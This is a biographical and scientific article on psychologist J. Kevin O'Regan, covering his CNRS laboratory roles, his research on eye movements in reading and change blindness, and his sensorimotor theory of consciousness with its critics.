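# J. Kevin O'Regan's scientific career, from eye movements to a theory of consciousness

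## Who is J. Kevin O'Regan, and what posts has O'Regan held?

J. Kevin O'Regan is an English experimental psychologist who trained in theoretical physics and moved to Paris in 1975 to work at the Centre National de la Recherche Scientifique (CNRS), the French national research organisation. O'Regan first studied eye movements in reading, then change blindness, the failure to notice a large change in a scene when it coincides with a brief visual disruption. Next came a sensorimotor theory of consciousness, which treats an experience as a way of interacting with the world. O'Regan concludes from this theory that machines could feel, a conclusion reached through laboratory research on vision rather than through philosophy or computing.

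When someone reads a line of print, their eyes pause on one spot, then jump quickly to the next. Psychologists call the pause a fixation and the jump a saccade. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like for the one who has it, such as the redness of red or the hurt of a pain. O'Regan calls this "feel". *How voluntary control over information and body movements determines "what it's like"* (O'Regan, 2023) distinguishes feel from the ability to report an experience or to change one's plans because of it, an ability that many laboratories already study. A traffic sensor can register a red light and pass that information on, but whether being the sensor feels like anything is a separate question that is much harder to test.

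### Physics, reading and a Cambridge doctorate

O'Regan remembers being interested in machines before vision. Asked about childhood games in *What would the robots play?*, an interview for the journal *Avant* (Duch, Nowakowski and Wachowski, 2011), O'Regan recalled being "obsessed with the idea of building a machine that could think" in 1958, at the age of about 10, when computers were only starting to exist. O'Regan found a kit for building an electrical device that could play tic-tac-toe and solve problems in Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false on which digital computers run. O'Regan also left a home-made microwave transmitter on overnight to see if it would cook a sausage, but in the morning the sausage was not even warm.

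This story calls for some caution, because O'Regan told it more than fifty years later, with a book on consciousness about to appear, and people tend to remember the parts of a childhood that fit what came afterwards. O'Regan studied theoretical physics at the University of Sussex and then at Cambridge, though the years of those studies remain uncertain, and wrote a doctoral thesis at Cambridge on reading rather than on thinking machines. *Structural and contextual constraints on eye movements in reading* is dated 1975 and was still unpublished when O'Regan cited it four years later in an article on what controls the size of saccades.

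It is also unclear why a physicist turned to studying reading, but O'Regan's remarks on method give some idea of what carried over. O'Regan told Duch and colleagues that intuition had mattered more than imagination. In O'Regan's account, intuition starts as a vague feeling that two things are related, and the feeling is scientifically useful only if there is a "mechanistic link" between them. In the same interview, O'Regan criticized both professions involved in the later work. O'Regan said that philosophers had helped make O'Regan's thoughts more precise, but that they cared more about forms of argument than about explaining physical phenomena. Scientists, O'Regan said, tended to "grind out more experiments" in the same direction as their colleagues, often without caring whether their concepts made sense. O'Regan's examples of such concepts included "representation" and "attention", both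 common terms in the psychology of vision.

### The CNRS and its shared laboratories

O'Regan's entire career since the doctorate has been in the CNRS system. Unlike a university, the CNRS hires scientists into permanent research posts with no duty to teach. It runs few of its laboratories alone. Most are *unités mixtes de recherche* (UMRs), or joint research units, which it sets up with a university or another institution of higher education. Both partners supply staff and money, so colleagues in the same laboratory, often on the same project, may have different employers.

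The CNRS employed much of the staff at the Integrative Neuroscience and Cognition Center (INCC), the laboratory listed on O'Regan's recent papers. According to *Rapport d’évaluation de l’unité INCC* (2024), a review by Hcéres, the national body that evaluates research units, the CNRS employed all 20 of the centre's full-time researchers and 10 of its 17 permanent support staff at the end of 2022. The 12 academics who also teach had other employers, mostly Université Paris Cité. When calculating publication rates, the evaluators count a CNRS researcher as one full research post and a teaching academic as half a post.

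Joint units run on contracts of four or five years, with an evaluation before each renewal. A unit that renews, splits or merges may get a new number, name or set of parent institutions. O'Regan's affiliations all involve the CNRS, and since the late 2000s they have shared an address at 45 rue des Saints-Pères in central Paris, but these changes can make them look like a series of different jobs.

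### Two laboratories, one after the other

The first laboratory that O'Regan directed was the Laboratoire de Psychologie Expérimentale, part of the Institut de Psychologie in Boulogne-Billancourt, on the western edge of Paris. O'Regan was its last director before it was dissolved in 2006. It is less clear when the directorship began. A project file from IBISC (2002), a computing laboratory at the university of Évry, lists O'Regan as the psychology laboratory's contact for a joint project with a group at the technological university in Compiègne and another that studied the motor system. This shows that O'Regan was at the laboratory and could speak for it by 2002, but a contact person need not be the director.

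The old laboratory was dissolved through a merger with a neighbouring one on cognition and development. Members of both founded the Laboratoire Psychologie de la Perception (LPP) in 2006, and it became a joint unit in January 2007. These dates come from *Laboratoire Psychologie de la Perception* (2013), the report of a committee that visited in November 2012 for AERES, the evaluation agency that preceded Hcéres. The committee credited O'Regan with the idea of a laboratory devoted to perception and with bringing many talented researchers together in it.

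The sources disagree about when O'Regan's term as director began. AERES gives 2007, while RNSR's *Laboratoire psychologie de la perception* (2014), an entry in the national register of research units, gives 1 January 2008. The same entry dates the laboratory's creation to 2008, a year after it had become a joint unit. The 2008 date is therefore probably when the register's record starts, and 2007 seems the better date for the start of O'Regan's term.

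The end date of O'Regan's term as director is more certain than the start date. RNSR's *LPP Laboratoire psychologie de la perception* (2017) lists Andrei Gorea, another CNRS researcher, as director from 1 January 2014. The AERES committee listed O'Regan as director for 2012–2013. It had also met Gorea, who had written the plan for the next contract, and it remarked that the handover had gone without difficulty or conflict. O'Regan was therefore director for about seven years, from 2007 to the end of 2013.

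O'Regan described the laboratory near the end of that time in an abstract for a 2012 meeting of British neuropsychiatrists, O'Regan (2012), *The illusion of seeing*. The laboratory had about 80 members: 25 permanent researchers, 7 technical and administrative staff, and some 45 doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and visitors. They occupied about 800 square metres at the Saints-Pères centre and had further space at the École Normale Supérieure (ENS), an elite college. The CNRS and Université Paris Descartes funded the laboratory jointly. O'Regan thanked two co-directors, Gorea and Jacqueline Fagard, a specialist in infant development. The evaluators' figures for June 2012 add up to about 90 people, with more students and support staff than O'Regan reported but a similar number of permanent researchers and professors (23).

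The laboratory had four teams, which worked on vision, hearing, speech perception, and the development of perception and action in children. O'Regan belonged to the vision team. A laboratory council met every two months to discuss recruitment and money, but the teams, rather than the director, mostly decided what to research. Much of their research had little to do with O'Regan's theory. For example, the hearing team studied how hearing loss disturbs the perception of timing in sound, and the speech team studied how newborns pick out regularities in syllables.

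The evaluation committee gave the laboratory the top grade, A+, on all six criteria and called it "a jewel of French psychology". Between 2007 and mid-2012 the laboratory's permanent researchers and professors published 336 articles in recognised journals, and the unit counted 43 completed doctoral theses. It also held five grants from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds projects led by individual scientists. The committee described O'Regan as one of the most successful researchers in the world on visual consciousness.

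The committee's praise is good evidence that O'Regan could found and run a first-rate laboratory, and that specialists took O'Regan's research seriously. The panel included Karl Gegenfurtner, a leading vision scientist from Giessen in Germany. But the committee was evaluating a research unit, and more than twenty people produced the 336 articles. Its praise is not evidence for or against the sensorimotor theory, which the report barely discusses.

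### After the directorship

The laboratory split just as O'Regan stepped down. Changes in the organisation of the Paris universities moved the hearing team and part of the vision team to the ENS, where in January 2014 they became a separate unit, the Laboratoire des Systèmes Perceptifs. Hcéres' *Rapport d’évaluation de l’unité LSP* (2023) names O'Regan as the director of the laboratory that divided. It also calls the other half the INCC, but that half kept the name LPP for another five years.

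O'Regan stayed with that half but changed teams, moving from the vision team to the one on perception, action and cognitive development. The AERES committee cited this as an example of cooperation between the teams. O'Regan's research subject changed too, as shown by the publications listed on *j kevin oregan*, a member page of Université Paris Descartes' baby laboratory. In 2014 O'Regan, Fagard and Lauriane Rat-Fischer published a study that followed infants over time as they learned to use a rake-like tool. A 2015 paper asked whether humour helps 18-month-olds learn a new use of a tool by watching someone else, and a 2017 paper examined how young babies respond to a vibration on a limb. These studies are still related to the theory. If perceiving depends on knowing how one's own movements change what one senses, infants must somehow acquire that knowledge, and a baby who responds to a vibration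 by moving the wrong arm has not fully acquired it.

The next merger created the centre with which O'Regan is now affiliated. Hcéres' *Centre de Neurosciences Intégratives et Cognition* (2018) describes the plan to combine four teams from the LPP, two from a laboratory of neurophysics and physiology, and two from a federation of neuroscience groups, all already at the Saints-Pères centre, with one team from another Paris university. RNSR's *INCC Centre neurosciences intégratives et cognition* (2024) dates the new centre to 2019. By the end of 2022 it had 106 people and a much broader scope than the LPP, with research ranging from the cells that support neurons to language in newborns. The evaluators of 2024 still listed FEEL, the ERC project on O'Regan's theory, among the centre's European grants.

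The university changed as well. Paris Descartes ceased to exist on 31 December 2019, after a merger. In a report on another of its laboratories, Hcéres lists the university's successive names as Université Paris Descartes, Université de Paris and Université Paris Cité. Hcéres dates the two later names loosely, and the register lists Université Paris Cité as a parent of the INCC from 2020. A 2012 paper by O'Regan and another from 2023 therefore list different laboratories and universities, although O'Regan had not moved building. The 2023 article lists the INCC, the CNRS and Université Paris Cité, and adds the Planet Learning Institute.

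O'Regan now has emeritus status, which in France allows a retired researcher to keep a place in a laboratory and go on working there. The evidence is a notice for a talk at Science of Intelligence, a Berlin research centre, titled *How to make a machine that is conscious and really feels*. Its short biography introduces O'Regan as "emeritus ex-director" of the LPP. The notice is dated 9 May, without a year. The biography still names Paris Descartes as the university, but speakers reuse old biographies, so that is a poor guide to when the talk took place. The year in which O'Regan became emeritus is missing from this report, as are the dates of any promotions within the CNRS.

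O'Regan has continued to do research since retiring. According to the biography, O'Regan now works on the sensorimotor approach to phenomenal consciousness and its applications to child development and robotics. The talk's abstract ends with the prediction that machines that really feel "are coming very soon", but the publications have more modest subjects. *J. Kevin O'Regan*, an author page in a database of computer science papers, lists a 2022 study that used a simulated robot to explain how tool use develops, and an April 2025 preprint that presents a computational model of how infants explore in the "mobile paradigm". In that classic experiment, researchers use a ribbon to tie a baby's limb to a mobile above the cot, then watch whether the baby discovers that moving the limb moves the mobile.

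## How did research on reading lead to change blindness?

O'Regan spent much of the 1970s and 1980s studying where readers' eyes land in a word and what difference this makes. The landing place matters because the eye sees sharply only at the centre of gaze. One degree to the side, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, acuity drops to about 60% of its best, and one degree covers only three or four letters of ordinary print. A reader who fixates the first letter of a long word therefore sees the end of it poorly. *Visual Constraints in Written Word Recognition* (Brysbaert and Nazir, 2005) reviews the research that grew out of this fact.

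### The best place to look in a word

Readers mostly fixate words somewhere between the beginning and the middle. In 1981 O'Regan suggested that they aim there because acuity falls off so steeply that a word should be easier to recognise from near its middle than from either end. He tested the idea in 1984 with Ariane Lévy-Schoen, a frequent co-author, and two other colleagues. Participants looked at a gap between two short vertical lines, one above the other. A word then appeared, shifted sideways so that a chosen letter fell in the gap. By varying the shift, the experimenters could make people start from any letter and compare the results.

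Readers recognise a word fastest when their first fixation lands on a particular place in it, now known as the optimal viewing position. In languages that run from left to right, this lies between the beginning and the middle of the word, and starting from the last letter hinders recognition more than starting from the first. According to Brysbaert and Nazir, the effect appears whether people read the word aloud, decide if it is a real word or identify it after a brief flash. In *Optimal Viewing Position Effect in Word Recognition*, O'Regan and Jacobs (1992) found a strong effect of position using common and rare words of 4 to 11 letters.

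O'Regan and Lévy-Schoen called this place the "convenient viewing position" and estimated that the eyes spend about 20 milliseconds longer on a word for each letter by which they miss it. Most of the extra time comes from making a second fixation, not from longer fixations. A reader who lands well usually needs only one, fairly long, fixation, while a reader who lands badly tends to make two short ones that together last about 75 milliseconds longer. The length of the first of these two depends mainly on the mechanics of moving the eye, so it is a poor guide to how hard the word is to process.

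To see how far blurred letters alone could explain this, Tatjana Nazir, O'Regan and A. M. Jacobs measured in 1991 how well people could identify one letter hidden in a row of k's. Recognition fell off 1.8 times more steeply to the left of fixation than to the right. They then assumed that a reader recognises a word only after identifying every letter in it. Brysbaert and Nazir illustrate the calculation with a five-letter word. The reader always identifies the fixated letter, and the chance of identifying the others drops by 6 percentage points per letter to the right and about 11 to the left. If the reader fixates the second letter, the chance of recognising the word is 0.89 × 1 × 0.94 × 0.88 × 0.82, or about 60%. It is 52% from the first letter, 57% from the middle one and 27% from the last.

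That simple model predicts the curve's lopsided shape but too few correct answers, partly because people can guess a word like "table" from "tabl". Three factors besides blur also affect the curve: word beginnings usually carry more information than endings, practice makes words easier to recognise in the parts of the visual field where they usually fall, and the left half of the brain, which handles language in most people, receives the right side of the visual field directly. In Arabic, which runs from right to left, the curve is roughly symmetrical because the first two factors then oppose the third.

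Later researchers have used the result as a measuring tool. *On the optimal viewing position for object processing* (2016) compares words with pictures of objects to find out how much of the effect is specific to language. Related work concerns the visual span, the number of letters a reader can recognise without moving the eyes. In *Psychophysics of reading. XX. Linking letter recognition to reading speed*, Legge, Mansfield and Chung (2001) draw on a model in which O'Regan predicted a span of about 15 characters for small print. They also note that shrinking the print further does not increase the span.

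### A steady world and a jumping eye

To readers, the whole page looks sharp and still, rather than like a view through a small moving window. Yet their eyes jump two to four times a second, as Drissi-Daoudi, Öğmen and colleagues (2020) note in *Object identity determines trans-saccadic integration*, and each jump shifts the image on the retina. This puzzle of visual stability had occupied psychologists for over a century by the time Irwin, Brown and Sun published *Visual Masking and Visual Integration Across Saccadic Eye Movements* (1988).

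The usual answer was that the brain joins successive glances into one internal picture. It would briefly store each view, align it with the next according to where things are in the world, and add the two together. Simons and Levin (1997), in *Change blindness*, compare this to laying one overhead transparency on another. Jonides, Irwin and Yantis (1982), in *Integrating visual information from successive fixations*, reported experimental evidence of a memory image that summed information in this way.

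O'Regan and Lévy-Schoen looked for the same summing in 1983 and did not find it. They made two sets of line segments that formed a string of letters only when superimposed, then showed one set before a saccade and the other after it. If people added one glance to the next, the participants should have been able to read the letters, but they could not. By 1991 Irwin, who had worked on the 1982 experiment, was among the researchers arguing that no such store exists. Some information does carry over from one fixation to the next, but much less than a picture of the whole scene. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues conclude that what people combine across a saccade depends on the identity of the object.

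In *Solving the "real" mysteries of visual perception*, O'Regan (1992) proposed that the visible scene serves as an outside memory, which a person consults by looking. This would explain why the world looks so complete even if there is no internal picture of it. On this view, the feeling that a rich scene is present all at once is "a kind of illusion" that comes from being able to look at any part of the scene immediately.

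O'Regan later explained the idea to Duch and colleagues by comparing it to a refrigerator light. The light seems to be always on because it is on whenever anyone opens the door to check. Similarly, any detail a person wonders about is there as soon as they turn their eyes or attention to it, so they never notice it missing. The comparison shows that an impression of endless detail does not require endless detail in the brain. It cannot show whether brains work this way, which O'Regan called "an empirical question".

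It suggests a test. If people rely on the scene itself as a memory, they should have trouble noticing when an experimenter changes it, provided nothing draws their attention to the change as it happens.

### Changes that people miss

Other researchers had already found such failures. In the 1970s and 1980s W. A. Phillips and Harold Pashler showed people simple patterns or letters, removed them for a moment and brought them back with one item altered. People detected the change poorly if the gap lasted more than 60 to 70 milliseconds. In 1979 George McConkie, a reading researcher in Illinois, and David Zola found that readers mostly failed to notice when letters switched between capitals and lower case during a saccade. McConkie's student John Grimes then changed photographs during saccades, and half the observers didn't notice when he swapped the heads of two cowboys on a bench.

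Change blindness therefore came out of reading research in McConkie's laboratory as well as O'Regan's. Ronald Rensink, a computer scientist turned psychologist, found a way to produce it without relying on eye movements. In *To Have Seen or Not to Have Seen*, Rensink (2018) recalls being stunned by a talk Grimes gave at a Vancouver conference. Rensink later joined Cambridge Basic Research, a laboratory in Massachusetts funded by Nissan, and wanted to know why drivers sometimes hit things that were in plain view. The laboratory could not afford equipment that altered a picture during a saccade, so Rensink imitated the blur of a saccade by putting a brief blank between the two pictures. He asked a colleague to say when the change became visible, hoping for a delay of about a second, but the colleague was still looking for it after that.

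O'Regan and James Clark, an electrical engineer at McGill University, were visiting the laboratory and helped write up the work. Credit for the flicker method therefore belongs to Rensink, although O'Regan had already proposed a theory that the results seemed to fit. The three first presented the technique at a 1995 conference, in *Image Flicker is as Good as Saccades*.

*To See or Not to See* (Rensink, O'Regan and Clark, 1997) reported the full study, which used 48 colour photographs of real scenes, each paired with an altered version in which something changed colour, moved, or appeared and disappeared. Each picture was shown for 240 milliseconds, followed by a grey blank for 80 milliseconds. The original appeared twice, then the altered version twice, and this sequence repeated for up to a minute. Ten people, who knew there would be a change, searched for it and had to describe it correctly.

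Before the experiment, five other people described the scenes. Anything at least three of them mentioned counted as a central interest, and anything none of them mentioned counted as a marginal interest. Observers took an average of 4.7 seconds to find central changes and 10.9 seconds to find marginal ones, although the marginal changes covered slightly more of the picture. Some changes took 50 seconds to find. Without the blanks, the average was 0.9 seconds.

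Rensink and colleagues also tested two other explanations. To check whether people had too little time to store each picture, they ran a second experiment in which each one stayed up without a break for 560 milliseconds. That barely helped. To check whether the flicker made things hard to see, they ran a third experiment in which they told people beforehand, in a word or two, which part would change. People then found the change much faster. That left attention as the explanation. Ordinarily, a change in a scene causes a small local flicker or movement, called a transient, which draws attention to the right place. A blank causes transients everywhere, so people have to search the scene piece by piece.

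A blank also hides the whole scene, so the interruption itself might make people miss the change. O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1999), in *Change-blindness as a result of 'mudsplashes'*, a one-page article in *Nature*, ruled this out. They briefly scattered a few small, high-contrast shapes over the picture, like mud hitting a windscreen, just as something else in it changed. People could still miss large changes, even though the shapes did not cover them. An earlier conference report, O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1996), *"Mud Splashes" Render Picture Changes Invisible*, describes the design in more detail. A prominent object changed every 6.2 seconds, and each change was accompanied by six ovals or squares about a tenth as wide as the picture.

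The third experiment returned to measuring eye position, which O'Regan knew from his research on reading. In *Picture Changes During Blinks* (O'Regan, Deubel and colleagues, 2000), ten students in Munich looked at 48 pictures while biting on a plate that kept their heads still. A computer tracked their eyes and changed the picture every time they blinked. The students knew that something would change, but nobody told them that their blinks were involved, and only two suspected a connection. If a student had not spotted the change after 15 blinks or 48 seconds, the computer made it while their eyes were open.

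People usually caught central changes on the first blink. With marginal changes, they most often noticed nothing until the computer intervened. More surprisingly, people missed a change more than 40% of the time even when their eyes were within one degree of it. When the eye was between 2 and 10 degrees away, they caught only about one change in ten. The reading experiments had shown that it helps to put the eye in the right place, but that was often not enough for noticing a change. O'Regan and colleagues concluded that people see the aspect of a scene they are attending to, which need not include everything at the point they are fixating.

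The 40% figure is less exact than it looks. The researchers had to discard 64 of 480 records, mostly because of false blink signals or eyes that moved too far, and they pooled all three kinds of change because too few records remained to analyse each kind separately. They also noted that the eyes tend to follow attention. Looking near a change may therefore help mainly because people are attending there, rather than because they see it more sharply.

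### Does a missed change mean that nothing was stored?

These experiments establish that people can miss large changes in plain view, but not that they miss them because the brain never stored the details. To notice a change, a person has to store the old view, keep it until the new one arrives and compare the two. A failure at any of these steps produces the same observable result, a missed change.

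Simons and Rensink (2005), in *Change blindness*, listed four possibilities that an experiment would have to rule out before anyone could conclude that the brain stores little. The brain might hold a detailed picture that fades or is replaced by the next one too soon. The picture might be stored in a part of the visual system that plays no role in noticing changes, or in a form that does not allow comparison. Or it might be usable but never compared with the next one. No study of change blindness had ruled out all four. This matters because Rensink had also co-written the 1997 paper, which took its results as support for the idea that people never form a complete, detailed representation of their surroundings.

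There is also direct evidence for the last possibility. In *Failures of retrieval and comparison constrain change detection in natural scenes*, Hollingworth (2003) found that viewers detected more changes when a cue, shown after the change, told them which object to check. The cue came too late to help them store the old object, so some viewers must have already had the information and failed to use it without the cue. Still, this evidence comes from changes that people did eventually detect.

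A stricter test is to ask people what they remember just after they miss a change. In one such test, 16 observers saw several line drawings for a second, then a short blank, then the drawings again, usually with one replaced. They then had to pick out the old object and, separately, the new one, each paired with a drawing that had not appeared. When they missed a change, they got both right 43% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, and remembering only one of the two objects could give at most about 41%. The result was only slightly above that limit, but the difference was statistically reliable and appeared in two further experiments. So at least sometimes, people remember both objects and still do not notice that one has replaced the other.

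Memory for scenes is also better than the idea of an outside memory suggests. Hollingworth and Henderson (2002), in *Accurate Visual Memory for Previously Attended Objects in Natural Scenes*, found that people could later tell an object they had attended to from another of the same kind, or from the same object turned another way. This rules out the extreme view that the brain keeps almost nothing. It is weaker evidence against the theory in the blink paper, which already allowed people to store the few things they had attended to, and it does not show that people have the complete internal picture O'Regan argued against in 1992.

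The philosopher Alva Noë raised a different objection shortly before he and O'Regan used change blindness as evidence in their 2001 paper. In *Beyond the grand illusion*, Noë, Pessoa and Thompson (2000) denied that these experiments show ordinary seeing to be an illusion, and named O'Regan's 1992 paper among those that had made this claim. They argued that change blindness seems shocking only if we think of seeing as building a detailed picture in the head. If seeing means exploring a scene over time, we have little reason to expect people to notice every change in it.

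Both of the main collaborators later drew back from the stronger inference. Rensink wrote in 2018 that the 1997 paper should have said only that change blindness can be explained without a store that adds up successive fixations. People's difficulty in seeing changes is weak evidence of how well they represent things that stay the same. O'Regan had conceded to Duch and colleagues in 2011 that change blindness supports the outside-memory idea, "although it does not prove it conclusively". He also accepted that the brain may store unattended information, which may unconsciously influence later behaviour. But he still maintained that people are aware of seeing essentially only what they need for their current task.

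## How did a view of seeing become a theory of consciousness?

Change blindness gave O'Regan a reason to doubt that people see by building a detailed picture in the head. It did not explain why seeing feels like anything, or why it feels different from hearing. O'Regan took up those questions with the philosopher Alva Noë. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) proposed that seeing is a way of exploring the world. When we move, what we sense changes in regular ways, which they called sensorimotor contingencies. On this view, we have the experience of seeing when we have mastered these regularities and are using them.

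They started from a problem with explaining experience by brain activity alone. If researchers found a rhythm of neural firing that accompanied every conscious sight, they would still have to explain why that rhythm produces an experience when oscillations elsewhere in nature produce none. Identifying the part of the brain that receives signals from the eyes doesn't explain why those signals seem visual, either. Philosophers call this problem the explanatory gap.

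### How seeing differs from hearing

O'Regan and Noë asked readers to imagine engineers steering a remote-controlled vessel around the wreck of the Titanic after a sea monster has scrambled the cables. The lights and dials no longer make sense, but by pressing buttons and watching what changes, the engineers can work out which signals come from the cameras and which levers move the vessel. The brain is in a similar position, since nothing in a nerve impulse itself shows whether it came from the eye or the ear.

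Vision and hearing follow different rules for how sensory input changes with movement. The image on the curved retina shifts and distorts when the eyes turn, expands when the body moves forward, contracts when the body moves back, and disappears during a blink. Eye movements and blinks don't affect sounds, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound's arrival at the two ears, and walking towards the source makes the sound louder while hardly altering its pitch. According to O'Regan and Noë, these differences make seeing visual and hearing auditory.

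The same reasoning applies to what people see. If the eye moves along a very long straight line, the line's image stays on the same receptors, so the signal doesn't change. This would be true even with a scrambled optic nerve. A brain could therefore detect straightness from the effect of a movement, without first working out how its signals encode shape. O'Regan later pursued this idea mathematically with David Philipona.

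It is hard to say which author contributed which idea, but their backgrounds give some indication. O'Regan brought research on eye movements and change blindness, and had argued since 1992 that the world serves as an outside memory. Noë had a doctorate in philosophy from Harvard, had written on how perception seems to fill in missing information, and was working on a book about perception and action.

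### From vision to every kind of feel

The 2001 paper was about vision. O'Regan and Noë then wrote a more general one with Erik Myin, a philosopher at the University of Antwerp. In *Sensory consciousness explained (better) in terms of 'corporality' and 'alerting capacity'* (O'Regan, Myin and Noë, 2005), they asked why seeing red has a feel while thinking about red does not.

They began by treating a feel as a skill that someone is exercising. Driving a Porsche differs from driving a tractor mostly in how the vehicle responds to the wheel and the accelerator. A driver who briefly closes both eyes and lets go of the controls gets very little sensory input but still has the experience of driving a Porsche. They concluded that the feel consists in being engaged in driving and knowing, without having to spell it out, what the car would do. They also criticized O'Regan's comparison of vision to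 a refrigerator light because it suggests that each check produces a small sensation, which would then need explaining too.

Thinking also involves skills, so they proposed two properties that set sensing apart. Corporality means that moving the body immediately changes the sensory input. Alerting capacity means that a sudden change in the input can grab attention. Someone looking at their grandmother loses sight of her when they blink, but blinking doesn't affect a memory of her. If her glasses suddenly vanished, the person's eyes would jump to the spot, but nothing would alert them if they forgot what her glasses looked like. The signal that draws the eyes is the same kind of transient that O'Regan's change blindness experiments had masked.

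Both properties can be measured, at least in principle, so O'Regan and his co-authors could predict that experiences with a little of each should have a little feel. Driving a Porsche fits this prediction, because only a few of the driver's movements affect the car, whereas almost any twitch affects what one sees. But for such cases they relied on what they thought most people would say about these experiences, which is weaker evidence than a survey or an experiment.

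### The sponge and the vital spirit

O'Regan's 2011 book, *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell*, extended the theory to phenomenal consciousness in general. Its simplest example is the softness of a sponge. O'Regan argues that softness is the fact that the sponge gives way when someone presses it. On this view, softness is a law about an interaction, so it is not located anywhere in the brain and no brain cells generate the feeling of it, although the brain makes the pressing and sensing possible.

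This also explains why soft things do not feel hard, since "soft" means giving way under pressure. It suggests why feels are so hard to describe, too. People can whistle a tune without being able to say where their tongue is, and they know just as little about what their muscles are doing when they squeeze a sponge.

O'Regan compares the search for a brain process that generates feel to the search for a vital spirit that gives organisms life. Biologists never found such a spirit, but they explained reproduction, metabolism and the other things living organisms do, and people lost interest in the original question. O'Regan (2014), in *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness*, expects the same to happen with the question of feel.

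The comparison shows that a question that seems deep can dissolve, but not that this one will. Biologists succeeded because what they had to explain about life turned out to be a set of things organisms do. O'Regan's critics dispute whether feel is also something organisms do. Paul Verschure, who interviewed O'Regan for the Convergent Science Network podcast just after the book came out, suggested that the theory might be true by definition. "That's right," O'Regan answered, and called it "a scientific trick" that lets people think about the problem in a new way. O'Regan also concedes in the 2014 paper that colours and smells do not seem to involve acting on the world as softness does, and calls the attempt to cover them "the wager of the sensorimotor theory".

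To explain why sensing feels like something while thinking does not, O'Regan now used four properties. Richness is the amount of detail that the world supplies. Bodiliness and grabbiness are other names for corporality and alerting capacity, and O'Regan, Myin and Noë had already used them in a 2004 paper. Insubordinateness means that the input can change when the perceiver has done nothing, as when a mouse runs across the floor. Together these properties give an experience its sensory presence, the quality of imposing itself on the person who has it.

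O'Regan uses these properties to explain why some signals reach the brain but produce little feeling. The sense of where one's limbs are has plenty of bodiliness, but it changes only when the limbs move, so it lacks insubordinateness. Blood sugar can fall sharply without interrupting a train of thought, so it lacks grabbiness. Obsessive thoughts are a harder case because they do grab attention. O'Regan told Verschure that people start to say such thoughts have a feel, though not a sensory one.

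### Being conscious of softness

In O'Regan's theory, consciousness requires cognitive access as well as sensory presence. Cognitive access is the ability to use a piece of information in thought, decision and report. A person who washes dishes while deep in conversation uses the softness of the sponge but is not conscious of it because they lack this access.

The book described consciousness in terms of two levels of access. O'Regan summarised them in *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"* (O'Regan and Block, 2012), an exchange with the philosopher Ned Block in the *Review of Philosophy and Psychology*. An absent-minded driver who stops at a red light uses the fact that the light is red. To be conscious of the red, the driver must also have access to the fact that they are using it. This resembles "higher-order" theories of consciousness, in which a mental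 state is conscious only if the person has a further thought about it.

By 2014 O'Regan thought this wording had caused misunderstandings, and he gave a fuller version using the example of a dishwashing robot. A robot that picks up the sponge rather than the plate because the sponge is soft is using softness, but few people would call it conscious of softness. Printing a message that it was checking for softness would not make it conscious either, since its washing routine could produce the message automatically. To be conscious of softness, the robot would have to know what it was doing in a wider context and be able to turn its attention to other things, such as the sound of a television, the tiredness in its limbs or the thought that reading would be more pleasant.

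If consciousness depends on such mental abilities, newborn babies and many animals have less of it than human adults, and may not consciously feel pain in the same way, "if at all". O'Regan accepts this uncomfortable consequence. He concludes that consciousness is a poor criterion for deciding whether to give babies anaesthetics, and that people need other reasons to give them.

O'Regan told Duch and colleagues in 2011 how this work differed from Noë's. He said he had separated raw feel from perception in general, developed the properties behind sensory presence, thought much more about cognitive access, and clarified the role of action, which the 2001 paper "overemphasized". Noë might describe the difference in another way. Many readers had taken the theory to mean that people must move to see. O'Regan explained to Verschure that people need only have moved at some time in their lives, so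 that they can recognise the present input as fitting a law they have already learned. In the same interview he admitted he had "totally neglected" the link to the physiology of the brain.

### Feel as a loss of control

O'Regan's 2023 paper on voluntary control reorganised the theory around where an experience seems to come from and how strongly it imposes itself.

Whether an experience seems to come from the outside world depends on how much people can control the flow of information by moving. It seems external when it has bodiliness, insubordinateness and a new property, interruptibility, which means that something can get between the source and the sense organ. Sounds from a loudspeaker have all three properties. When people listen through headphones, turning the head no longer changes the sound in the usual way, and the music seems to be inside the head. Hunger seems internal because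 eating relieves it only slowly and nothing outside can suddenly cut it off.

The more control an experience takes away from a person, the more strongly it imposes itself. O'Regan split this grabbiness into two effects, alerting and orienting. A loud bang alerts people and interrupts what they are doing. A small movement at the edge of vision draws their eyes towards it, which helps them go on exploring. Orienting is strongest in vision and hearing, and O'Regan uses it to explain why a visual scene seems continuously laid out in front of us, while we notice the feel of our socks only when we think about them. Pain and hunger also take over movement and motivation, and emotions do so more diffusely. When Verschure asked about emotions around 2011, O'Regan had replied that they needed more thought.

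O'Regan rated 12 kinds of experience on each property and called the result a first sketch. The ratings are his own judgements, so their agreement with how experiences seem is not an independent test. The paper does suggest an independent test in anatomy. If he is right, anatomists might find that the five classic senses have direct connections to brain areas where they can interrupt thinking, and that the senses of balance and limb position lack such connections.

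### Which laws count?

Block objected to the part of the theory that explains the quality of an experience. A huge number of laws connect what people do with what they sense, and Block argued that O'Regan cannot pick out the ones that matter without relying on the conscious experience they are supposed to explain.

Block's best evidence is an experiment that Mel Goodale and Kelly Murphy published in 1997. They placed rectangular blocks at positions from 5 to 70 degrees away from where people were looking, and measured the gap between thumb and forefinger as people reached for them. The grip was about equally accurate at every position. Yet by one standard measure, people's conscious ability to tell things apart is only about a tenth as good at 70 degrees as at 5. The laws that guide the hand seem to differ from those that match what people consciously see, and Block asked what entitles O'Regan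 to choose the laws that match conscious seeing.

O'Regan held that all the laws to which the brain is tuned count, meaning all those that make a difference to behaviour. On his view, being able to grasp a block accurately, or to step over a kerb without looking down, is part of what it is like to see out of the corner of the eye.

That reply answers the charge of circularity, because a scientist could find out which laws affect behaviour without asking what anyone experiences. But if the precision of the grip is part of the experience, then either people are wrong about their own experience when they say that things at the edge of vision look vague, or "what it is like" no longer means what they thought it meant.

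Block also pointed to mental images and dreams. These can resemble seeing, even though turning one's head in a dream may reveal anything. O'Regan answered that brain activity in such cases resembles that of normal seeing until some action shows that the usual laws do not hold. An afterimage looks red because the eye's receptors respond much as they would to a red surface, and it looks odd because it breaks other laws, such as by seeming to grow when one looks at something farther away. This explanation works well for afterimages. For dreams, however, O'Regan's 2023 paper still relies partly on the dreamer's "incorrect beliefs about sensorimotor laws". Block had already objected to using beliefs in this way. He argued that they belong to the part of the theory that explains whether someone is conscious of a quality, so they cannot also explain the quality.

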